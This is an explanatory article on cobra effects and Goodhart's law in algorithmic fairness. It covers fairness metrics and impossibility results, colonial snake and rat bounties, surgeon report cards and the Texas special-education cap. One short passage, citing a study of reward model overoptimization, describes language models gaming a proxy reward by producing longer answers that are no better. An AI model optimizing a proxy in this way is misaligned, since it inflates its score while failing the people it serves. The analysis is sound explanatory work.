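# Cobra effects in algorithmic fairness: how quick fixes for discrimination backfire and how their targets are gamed

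## How automated decisions discriminate and how the disparity is measured

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field shared by computer science, statistics and law, study whether computer-assisted decisions treat groups of people justly. Banks use computer systems to estimate who will default on a loan, hospitals to choose whom to screen for disease, courts to inform bail decisions and welfare offices to pick applications for investigation. A disparity is most troubling when it follows a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or nationality on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. The protected group is the people a remedy is meant to help. Some remedies have produced a cobra effect, meaning that they left the underlying problem worse than it would have been without them. To judge whether this has happened, one needs to know something about where disparities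 come from and the rates used to measure them.

### From past records to a decision

Most of these systems use supervised learning, a family of statistical methods that find patterns in past cases. Each case consists of features, which are the facts on file about a person, and a label, which records how the case turned out. The method uses many cases to build a model that takes in a new person's features and returns a score. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, compares the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, the share of people with those features who had the outcome. Real data never include enough people with each combination, so a model can only approximate the table.

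A score becomes a decision once somebody sets a threshold, the value above which the system acts. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong flag and a missed case are equally bad, a threshold of 50% minimizes the expected harm. If a missed case is much worse, the threshold should be lower. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold of 1.5% for diabetes screening.

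Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes these parts in a model that the city built to screen welfare applications. The city trained the model on its own past investigations, with "investigation worthy" as the label. None of the model's 15 features explicitly recorded an applicant's gender or racial background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home. A flag did not mean rejection, but the investigation itself could harm the applicant.

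### Where disparities come from

One source of discrimination is the label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but its files record only who was arrested, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, call this mismatch between the recorded outcome and the true one label bias. The mismatch can be large. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people whose records show no new offence probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the error affects both the model and any audit that uses the same records.

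In medicine, researchers have been able to check the label against a better measure. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a US health survey that included a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the person with diabetes. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Unequal access to care is probably part of the reason, because people who seldom see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed.

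Even when the labels are accurate, a model can work less well for one group because of its training data. Speech recognition systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say is probably because the training data contained too few recordings of Black speakers. Adding recordings may not be enough if the features are less informative for one group, a failure of what *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls subgroup validity. The training sample may also differ from the population the model is applied to. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

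The remaining source of disparity is a difference in base rates, which better data would not remove. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome, and it can differ between groups for many reasons, including past injustice. In the diabetes data, the model took race into account and its estimates matched the observed rates. Applying one medical standard to everyone still produced unequal screening rates, because 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients had an estimated risk above the 1.5% threshold.

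In practice these sources are hard to tell apart. An apparent difference in base rates may come from biased labels. *Classification* notes more generally that no measure computed only from scores, outcomes and group membership can identify the cause of a gap. The same numbers could result from a spiteful decision-maker or from an inequality that arose long before the decision.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

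The word "proxy" has two senses in this field, and a remedy for one does little about the other. A proxy feature is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode does in a segregated city. The link can be weak. In the textbook's example, visits to pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A single visit is poor evidence of a person's sex, but a model can combine many such weak signals from a browsing history into a fairly accurate guess.

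A proxy target is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the real goal, such as arrests instead of crime, or cost of care instead of need for care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that models trained on mismeasured targets can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than others. It is hard to detect because the recorded outcomes contain the same mistake as the model's predictions, so an auditor who compares the two will find the predictions accurate.

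Both kinds can occur in one model. Suppose it predicts arrest using a defendant's neighbourhood as a feature. Heavy patrols may make the neighbourhood a good predictor of arrest even if where someone lives has little to do with their behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an exact condition for leaving a feature out, which is that its correlations with the proxy target and the true outcome have opposite signs when the other features are held fixed. Adding such a feature makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

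### Measuring a disparity: a worked example

In a hypothetical example, a welfare office uses a tool to flag applications for a check. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 50% of applications contain an error, and in group B, 20% do. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the faulty applications, and 80% of the applications it flags are faulty. A confusion matrix sorts people by what the tool decided and what was true. The table below shows its four cells for each group, followed by the rates calculated from them.

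| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Faulty and missed (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct but flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct and left alone (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool flags. A rule of equal selection rates, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires this share to be the same in every group. An auditor can check this from the decisions alone, with no record of who truly had the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the measure. The American four-fifths rule, which compares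 the selection rates of two groups, is a measure of this type.

All the other rates require knowing the true outcome of each case, and each is calculated over a different set of people. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags. It is 100 of 500 in group A and 40 of 800 in group B, so a careful applicant from group A is four times as likely to face a needless check. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. It is 20% in both groups, so an investigator can rely on a flag equally whichever group the applicant comes from. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, and it is also equal in the two groups.

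Chouldechova shows that if a flag carries a penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between the two groups by the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a check takes an applicant ten hours, for example, applicants with correct forms lose an average of two hours in group A and half an hour in group B.

Another measure, calibration, applies to the score before thresholding. A score is calibrated within groups if about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the outcome, and the same holds at every other value. Calibrated scores may still lead to unequal false discovery rates after thresholding, because one group's scores may lie further above the threshold.

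By Lighthouse Reports' figures, the first version of Amsterdam's model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on two measures and against Dutch applicants on a third. It flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among people whose applications did not merit investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants. These rates imply that the city labelled roughly 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones in the data as meriting investigation. When base rates differ like this, some conflict between the measures is inevitable.

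### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Take a group with base rate p. The true positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every true positive there are FDR/(1 − FDR) false positives, where FDR is the false discovery rate. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate, FPR:

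FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this identity in terms of the positive predictive value, which is 1 − FDR. In the example, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rates must be 20% and 5%.

The office can shift the inequality from one measure to another but cannot remove it. Suppose it lowers the false positive rate in group A to 5% as well and keeps the false discovery rate at 20%. It can then flag only 25 correct applications and 100 faulty ones, so it misses 400 of the 500 errors in that group. Suppose instead that it raises the false positive rate in group B to 20% and still finds 80% of the errors there. Half of the flags in group B are then wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. Equal selection rates do not solve the problem either, even with a flawless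 tool. If the office checks 350 people in each group, group B has only 200 faulty applications to find, so at least 150 checks fall on people who made no mistake, while at least 150 errors in group A go unchecked.

The identity settled part of a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was right equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With equal false discovery and false negative rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black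 defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the rancour to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They ask for calibration within groups, for the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and for the same average score among people who do not. All of this is possible in only two situations. If base rates are equal, one can give everybody the group average, which is fair by these standards and not very informative. If prediction is perfect, everybody receives a 0 or a 1 and there are no errors to distribute. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores come about, so it covers a panel of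 human judges as much as a computer. (Chouldechova's identity also allows a tool that misses cases but never flags anyone wrongly, since both sides are then zero.)

A tool usually can't satisfy even two of the measures at once. A group's selection rate equals p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when the tool flags people with and without the outcome equally often, which makes it useless. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that when base rates differ, no informative score can satisfy any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration, except that a perfect score satisfies the last two. They also prove that passing a finite list of fairness tests never certifies a model as fair, because the model will fail some further test whenever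 the groups' data differ. This result depends on a very demanding idea of fairness, in which any statistical difference between the groups can count as a violation.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. In experiments on five real datasets, they found many models whose false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values were all close across groups, even with moderate differences in base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-equality on their own three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so much depends on how large a difference still counts as near-equality. In the welfare example, a better tool that found 95% of faulty applications in both groups and wrongly flagged 3% of correct applications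 in group A and 2% in group B would have false discovery rates of about 3% and 8%. Every error measure would then differ by less than five points between the groups, though the selection rates would remain at 49% and 21%. No similar solution is apparent for the original tool, which misses a fifth of the faulty applications and is wrong in a fifth of its flags.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question a different premise, that base rates are fixed. People may fill in forms more carefully if mistakes carry heavier penalties. An institution could first equalise the error rates and then adjust fines or benefits until both groups behave alike, which would remove the conflict between error rates and predictive value. But the same decision may then have to carry a heavier consequence for one group than for the other.

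Outside such cases, somebody has to choose which measure to equalise. Amsterdam's officials chose the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the size of the whole group. In the first model it was about 18% for non-Dutch applicants and 14% for Dutch applicants. The officials reasoned that an investigation without cause does real harm, that the groups should bear this burden evenly, and that using the false discovery rate would focus too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

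## What a cobra effect is, and which of the famous cases happened

Once officials have chosen a fairness measure, as Amsterdam's did, they may improve the number while the problem it stands for stays the same or even grows. The term "cobra effect" comes from a story about colonial India that probably never happened. A similar story from Hanoi is better documented but has a gap at an important point.

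### The cobras of Delhi

*The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) retells the usual version of the story, in which cobras plagued Delhi in the 1800s and the British administration offered a cash reward for every dead one. This worked for a while, but then some residents began farming cobras to kill for the reward. When officials found out, they ended the scheme, and the breeders released their now worthless snakes in the city. The German economist Horst Siebert named his 2001 book, *Der Kobra-Effekt*, after the story, and the term caught on.

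Bounties on snakes certainly existed. In 1873, according to the British Library (2012), Dr Edward Nicholson tried out a reward of 8 annas (half a rupee) per cobra in Bangalore, and villagers brought him more and more snakes. For its 2025 inquiry *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* (expanded in September 2026), the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, searched nineteenth-century newspapers, a naturalists' journal and government files for evidence that anyone bred snakes for the bounties. It found a rumour that people did, but no actual breeders.

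The rumour seems to have started in Madras, where the provincial government began in 1872 to pay two annas for each venomous snake. People killed 74 snakes for the reward in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873, and the bill for the year came to £15,728. Two months later the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper report on the cut mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money. The reporter doubted it, because the province had so much uncultivated land that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

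By 1877 the idea had reached officials in Bombay, who declined to raise their own rewards because this "would be simply to put a premium on breeding them", though they named no breeder. Ten years later the Bombay government asked the Bombay Natural History Society about this. Its secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that breeding for the reward was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, no cobra had ever bred in confinement. He thought the rumour came from people who picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. That practice adds no snakes, since the eggs would have hatched anyway.

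The Friends of Snakes Society has a stake in this question, because it protects snakes and wants writers to drop the term "cobra effect" as a slur on Indians. It also gives too much weight to Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government on India, who wrote in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they take so long to grow. The Society finds him especially credible because he supported bounties, but that support gave him a reason to dismiss an objection to them. Phipson's letter and the absence of any recorded prosecution are better evidence. The documents concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal rather than Delhi, and a small farm could have escaped notice anywhere. But the story requires breeding on a large scale, a mass release and more wild cobras at the end than at the start, and the Society found no contemporary record of any breeding operation.

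### The rats of Hanoi

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi feared that rats would bring plague from southern China. Rats had moved into the city's new sewers, and residents of the French quarter reported some climbing out of their toilets. The city offered a bounty. Officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked for only the tails and paid about a penny for each, the historian Michael Vann told Gilbert in 2018 (*Interview with Michael G. Vann*).

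Vann came across the episode by accident in the French colonial archives, in a file of about a hundred forms with daily totals of dead rats. He described the forms to Franceschini in 2020, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The totals began in April with a few hundred a day, often reached 7,000 to 14,000, and on one day passed 20,000. Then they fell, and the last form recorded none. Nothing in the file explained this, and Vann spent years piecing the story together from other records. After about three months, officials had noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so that they could breed. Officials also discovered rat farms in villages outside the city and a smuggling trade that drew on all of northern Vietnam.

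### Four conditions for a cobra effect

Opponents of a reform often predict that it will backfire, as the economist Albert Hirschman warned, so the term is worth defining strictly. A cobra effect requires that:

1. a remedy acts on a number, by rewarding, penalising or ordering a change in it;
2. the number stands for a problem;
3. the problem ends up worse than it would have been without the remedy;
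4. the remedy caused this.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the remedy would show what the remedy caused, but nobody can observe that alternative. Researchers instead compare the outcome with an earlier year or another place, so they have to ask whether something else changed at the same time. In Amsterdam, the number was the false positive share, and the problem was the burden of groundless investigations. The remedy there would count as a cobra effect if non-Dutch applicants ended up with more of that burden than if the city had left its model alone.

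The Delhi story, as people tell it, meets all four conditions, but the bounties that governments in India actually paid meet only the first two. Figures from the British Library for snakebite deaths in Madras are poor evidence that the bounty there did harm. Recorded deaths rose from 1,033 in 1871/72 to 2,094 in 1872/73, just as the bounty took off, but Fayrer himself called the returns for that period very imperfect, and a government that had just started to pay for dead snakes may also have started to count snakebite deaths more carefully.

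Hanoi clearly meets the first two conditions. Tails were a proxy for dead rats, dead rats for a smaller rat population, and a smaller population for less plague. The first proxy failed because catchers cut off tails and let the rats go. It is much less clear whether the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than it would otherwise have had. Vann calls even the daily count of dead rats a best guess, and living rats would have been harder still to count. Releasing a rat without its tail leaves the population unchanged, and a farmed rat adds to it only if it gets out. People also killed an unknown number of rats, which would have offset any increase. Vann told Franceschini that the hunt failed, but a failed hunt need not leave more rats than no hunt at all. Hanoi is therefore a documented case of gaming, very probably a waste of money, and a plausible but unproven cobra effect.

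### Neighbouring ideas

A remedy has a cobra effect when it worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. Remedies that change nothing, are expensive, or work at somebody else's expense don't qualify on those grounds alone. After the bounty failed, the French authorities in Hanoi quarantined the sick, burned their belongings and often their homes, and seized the bodies of the dead. Vann thinks these measures probably did weaken the epidemic, but they also angered the people who had to live under them. One may well think the measures did too much harm, but that harm was separate from the plague they were meant to reduce.

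The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote in 1936 about the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. His category is much wider than the cobra effect, because unanticipated consequences can be welcome or trivial. On a farm near Madras, for instance, bounties on snakes, squirrels and rats led to a great increase in birds, which the superintendent counted as an advantage. A cobra effect also doesn't have to be a surprise, since the Bombay officials of 1877 expected one.

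The idea closest to the cobra effect is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a social indicator influences decisions, the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

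Goodhart's law concerns the link between a measure and its goal, and that link can weaken while the goal still improves. Suppose an employer sets a target for promoting women, and the recorded number of promotions doubles, but half of the increase consists of new titles for old jobs. The measure has become less reliable, but more women hold better jobs than before. Campbell's law is closer to a cobra effect because it includes damage to the process itself, but that damage need not outweigh the target's benefits. A cobra effect can also happen when the measure stays accurate. If a rule makes employers reluctant to hire the people it protects, an accurate count of hires will show the drop in their hiring.

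### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises each in a line. The fairness examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Fairness example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure differs from the goal by some error, so the best scores owe something to luck. | A bank tests 200 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap in error rates. The gap is larger in use. |
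| Extremal | Measure and goal go together in the usual range but not far outside it. | Among firms where women make up 20% to 50% of interviewees, a higher share goes with fairer screening. One firm pushes the share to 90%. |
| Causal | Measure and goal go together without the measure influencing the goal. | Firms that care about equal pay tend to appoint a diversity officer. A law forces every firm to appoint one, and pay gaps stay the same. |
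| Adversarial | People with interests of their own manipulate the measure. | A lender under audit for its refusals persuades weak applicants to withdraw before it has to refuse them. |

The variants call for different responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat and illustrates it with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. If the coach knows how strongly height correlates with skill, he can use Bayes' rule to make a sensible estimate of how good the tallest candidate will be. Likewise, the bank in the table can retest its chosen model on fresh data. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because data from the usual range gives no sign that the link between the measure and the goal will fail outside it.

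With the causal kind, better statistics on the same correlation do not help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models and the scores used to train them, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. The rat catchers of Hanoi are a case of the adversarial kind. Their example also shows why this kind leads most naturally to a cobra effect. Once people can sell evidence of a problem, some may produce more of the problem.

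### When maximising a measure does harm

Even without anyone gaming it, a measure can mislead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ (xi) is the error. Someone has many options to choose from, such as candidate models or policies. They cannot observe G, so they keep only the options whose M is above some bar. An option can clear the bar because its goal value is high or because its error is large. The effect of raising the bar depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. The tail is thin under a normal distribution (the bell curve), where very large errors almost never occur, and heavy under a power law, where they are rare but never negligible.

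For a worked example, let the goal lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Let the error be independent of it, with a chance of exceeding x that shrinks in proportion to 1/x^2.5. An option with goal value g clears a bar of m if its error exceeds m − g. The chance of this for the best option (g = 1), divided by the chance for the worst (g = 0), is

(m/(m − 1))^2.5

At a bar of 2, the best option is 5.7 times as likely to get through as the worst. At a bar of 11 it is 1.27 times as likely, and at a bar of 101 only 1.03 times. Options clear a bar that high almost only because of a huge error, so their quality hardly matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot the average goal value of the selected options in a case like this. As selection gets stricter, the average rises at first, then drops sharply to the level random selection would give.

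Results are better when the error has thinner tails. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the best option keeps a constant advantage, and the average goal value levels off instead of falling. If goal and error both follow the normal distribution, the goal keeps improving, although the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options goes to zero extremely slowly.

So heavy-tailed error can make strict selection worse than moderate selection. This is still not a cobra effect, because the outcome is no worse than with no selection. When the error is independent of the goal, a higher goal value never lowers an option's chance of meeting the cutoff, so the selected options are on average at least as good as a random draw.

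The picture changes if bad options have wilder errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but the tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. The very highest scores then belong mostly to terrible options, and the average goal value falls without limit as the bar rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example that is easier to calculate. The goal value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and options with low values are prone to large errors. Among options that score above a high bar m, the average goal value is roughly

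(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and b is larger when the tail is lighter. With η = 1 and b = 3, the options that score above 20 have an average goal value of about 0.0025. A random draw would have given 1. By the comparison with no remedy, this does qualify as a cobra effect. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the fall faster in this example, because it ties an error of a given size to an even lower goal value. How heavy the tail is therefore matters less, on its own, than which options the large errors belong to.

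(The two papers use "strong Goodhart" differently. For El-Mhamdi and Hoang the law is strong when pushing the measure further harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word for cases where the goal sinks to its minimum, and call the return to a random draw weak.)

Fairness measures can have heavy tails too. Suppose a regulator ranks offices by the selection rate of the protected group divided by the rate for everyone else. In an office with few applicants, one or two decisions can push this ratio to 10 or 20 by chance. The top of the ranking will then contain many small offices, whether or not they are fair. If small offices treat the protected group worse than large ones, a regulator who tells every office to copy the top-ranked ones will do harm.

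For heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strictly to select by a measure. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and picking the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. When they let the goal follow a power law too, with a thinner tail than the error's, the harm in their calculation began only when selecting about one option in four million.

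They also simulated a toy recommendation system whose measure underestimated how easily users get hooked. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version with the highest measure scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence that the law applies in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications, and they note that their model leaves out people who manipulate the measure on purpose. The rat catchers in Hanoi did this with the tails they handed in.

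## Targets for schools and surgeons that changed who was served

Unlike the rat catchers of Hanoi, surgeons and school districts can improve their numbers without deceiving anyone, by choosing whom to serve. In New York, the racial gap in heart operations widened after the state published surgeons' death rates. In Texas, a limit on special education kept disabled children from getting help, but a different limit in the same monitoring system seems to have left Black pupils better off.

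### New York's report cards for heart surgeons

In 1989, New York began tracking deaths from coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery. *The Impact of Provider-specific Report Cards on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume* recounts that the newspaper Newsday sued to obtain the figures for individual surgeons. The state first published them in December 1991. The reports gave each surgeon's number of operations and risk-adjusted death rate, and marked surgeons whose results were unusually good or bad.

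Risk adjustment is meant to protect surgeons who accept very sick patients. Statisticians estimate each patient's chance of dying from the medical record and add these chances up to get a surgeon's expected deaths. To get the published death rate, they divide actual deaths by expected deaths and multiply by the state's average death rate. A hypothetical surgeon with 100 patients, two expected deaths and two actual deaths, in a state where 2% of patients die, has a published rate of 2%. Ten more patients need surgery. The formula gives each a 5% chance of dying, but the surgeon, who has met them, thinks it is 10%. If the surgeon is right and accepts them all, expected deaths rise to 2.5 and actual deaths to about 3, so the published rate rises to 2.4%. If the surgeon turns them away, the rate stays at 2% and the refusals are not published.

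The incentive therefore depends on risks that a surgeon perceives but the formula leaves out. Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005), in *Racial profiling*, reasoned that if doctors believe Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to do badly, report cards could lead them to avoid those patients. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by their group's average when facts about the person are missing. Doctors can discriminate in this way without hostility, and even if their belief about the group is false.

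To test the idea, Werner and colleagues compared how the gap in bypass surgery between white patients and Black and Hispanic patients changed in New York after its first report card with how it changed in other states. The gap widened in New York immediately after publication but did not change significantly in the comparison states. They also looked at two heart procedures that the report card did not cover: catheterisation, which doctors use to examine the arteries, and angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a balloon. The gaps in these procedures did not change differently in New York than elsewhere, so a general worsening in the care of minority patients is an unlikely explanation. The gap in bypass surgery later returned to about its earlier size.

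The study can't establish why the gap widened. Hospital records show who had an operation, but not who asked for one or who said no. Surgeons may have turned minority patients away, cardiologists may have stopped referring them, or the patients may have declined. A survey that Werner and Asch cite in a companion paper, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, found that 67% of New York's heart surgeons had refused at least one patient they considered high risk in the previous year. But surgeons also refused some patients before 1991, and the figure doesn't show whether race played a part. The blog also reports that in Pennsylvania, which introduced report cards too, 59% of cardiologists said that finding a surgeon for high-risk patients had become harder. This figure is more useful because it concerns a change.

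Researchers disagree about whether the report cards harmed patients overall. Dranove and colleagues (2003) studied older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania and concluded that the cards raised spending and worsened health, at least in the short run. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, healthier patients had more bypass operations with no measurable benefit. Hospitals avoided all kinds of heart surgery on sicker patients, who then had more heart failure and more repeat heart attacks.

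A Duke University study was more favourable. According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, it found no decline in access to bypass surgery among New Yorkers aged 65 or over, no sign that the programme had forced high-risk patients out of state, and markedly better results from the operations. But its access data covered 1987 to 1992, which included only about a year after the publication of surgeons' names. An average for all older patients could also hide reduced access among the sickest.

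The report cards meet the four-condition test for a cobra effect if Dranove and colleagues are right, since the death rates were used as a measure of the quality of heart care and sicker patients ended up with worse care. The racial gap is a separate harm, because the state was not trying to narrow that gap when it published the rates. The size of the gap also doesn't measure how much minority patients lost. If some of the extra operations on white patients had no benefit, that part of the widening did not harm Black and Hispanic patients.

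One proposed remedy is to show the ratings only to the doctors concerned, according to *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Doctors could still learn from the results and would have less reason to refuse patients, but patients could no longer use the ratings to choose a surgeon.

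### The 8.5% benchmark in Texas

American law entitles every child with a disability to a free and suitable education, and requires states to look for children who need special services, such as a classroom aide, small-group teaching, therapy or easier tests. Texas faced a budget cut in 2003, and in 2004 its legislators discussed capping special education to control costs. Later that year the Texas Education Agency, which supervises the state's schools, introduced a monitoring system that gave a district the best rating on one indicator if no more than 8.5% of its pupils were in special education. The rating worsened above 8.5%, and again above 11% and 15%.

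The agency later maintained that 8.5% was never a goal and that the indicator was meant only to keep schools from placing children in special education who didn't need it. It also said that only a rate above 15% could by itself lead to state intervention. Many district officials nonetheless treated 8.5% as a limit. "We live and die by compliance," one special-education director told the *Houston Chronicle*, whose 2016 investigation brought the benchmark to public attention.

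The number of Texas pupils in special education fell accordingly, from 509,401 in 2003–04 to 477,281 in 2016–17, while total enrolment grew by more than a million (U.S. Department of Education, 2018). Had the 2003–04 rate held, about 150,000 more children would have been in special education in 2016–17.

DeMatthews and Knight (2019) compared Texas with the rest of the country in *The Texas Special Education Cap*. Between 2004–05 and 2014–15, the share of pupils in special education fell from 11.8% to 9.0% in Texas, but only from 13.9% to 13.2% elsewhere. In the fifth of Texas districts with the highest rates before the benchmark, the rate fell from 18.7% to 10.1%. By 2014–15, noticeably more Texas districts were just below the 8.5% benchmark than just above it, while other states showed no such bunching at that point. Nothing about disability itself would cause bunching there, so it is good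 evidence that officials were managing the count.

Federal investigators visited twelve districts to find out how they had kept special education numbers down. One had planned to have its central office review every evaluation request, and listed "decreased SPED representation" (fewer pupils in special education) as the goal. In another, the superintendent said he pressured administrators when the numbers were too high because the school board pressured him. Many schools kept struggling children in extra-help programmes in ordinary classrooms and delayed their formal evaluations. One family that had brought its child's evaluation from another state waited three and a half years for a new one while the child received ten minutes of extra help a day.

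Some children got help under a different disability law, which provides aids and adjustments in ordinary schooling. The number of pupils it covered rose from 55,434 in 2004 to 132,078 in 2011–12. School staff attributed the growth to the law's wider coverage, but the investigators also found that schools had used this help as a reason not to evaluate children.

In January 2018 the department concluded that the benchmark had caused the decline and that Texas had broken federal law by failing to find all children with disabilities, provide them with a suitable education and supervise its districts. Investigators found no evidence that schools in the districts they examined had wrongly placed children in special education. Texas had banned such indicators in 2017, but in October 2021 the department's special-education office, OSEP (2021), wrote to the state about its continued noncompliance.

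### What happened to the children who lost services

Children who leave special education are usually doing better than those who stay, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. In *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, Ballis and Heath (2021) instead compared children with different exposure to the benchmark. They followed 227,555 children who had been in special education in fifth grade, at about age ten, before the benchmark took effect. Districts far above 8.5% were under more pressure than districts near it, and younger children spent more of their school years under the policy than older ones. If the benchmark did harm, outcomes should have worsened most for younger children in high-rate districts.

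For a child exposed to the policy throughout grades five to nine in an average district, the chance of losing special education rose by 3.7 percentage points, the chance of finishing high school fell by 2.0 points, and the chance of entering college fell by 1.2 points. The policy did not affect children who had already passed ninth grade when it began, or children with severe disabilities, whom schools could not easily remove from special education. Both results make it less likely that outcomes in the high-rate districts were declining for some other reason.

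These averages include many children who kept their services. To estimate the harm to a child who lost them because of the policy, Ballis and Heath looked at children with milder conditions who spent most of the day in ordinary classrooms. In this group, the policy raised removals by 4.31 percentage points and lowered high school completion by 2.24 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that about 52 fewer children finished high school for every 100 who lost services. The same calculation for college entry gives 38 fewer. Both estimates are very imprecise, as their standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 16 to 88 for high school completion and 3 to 73 for college entry.

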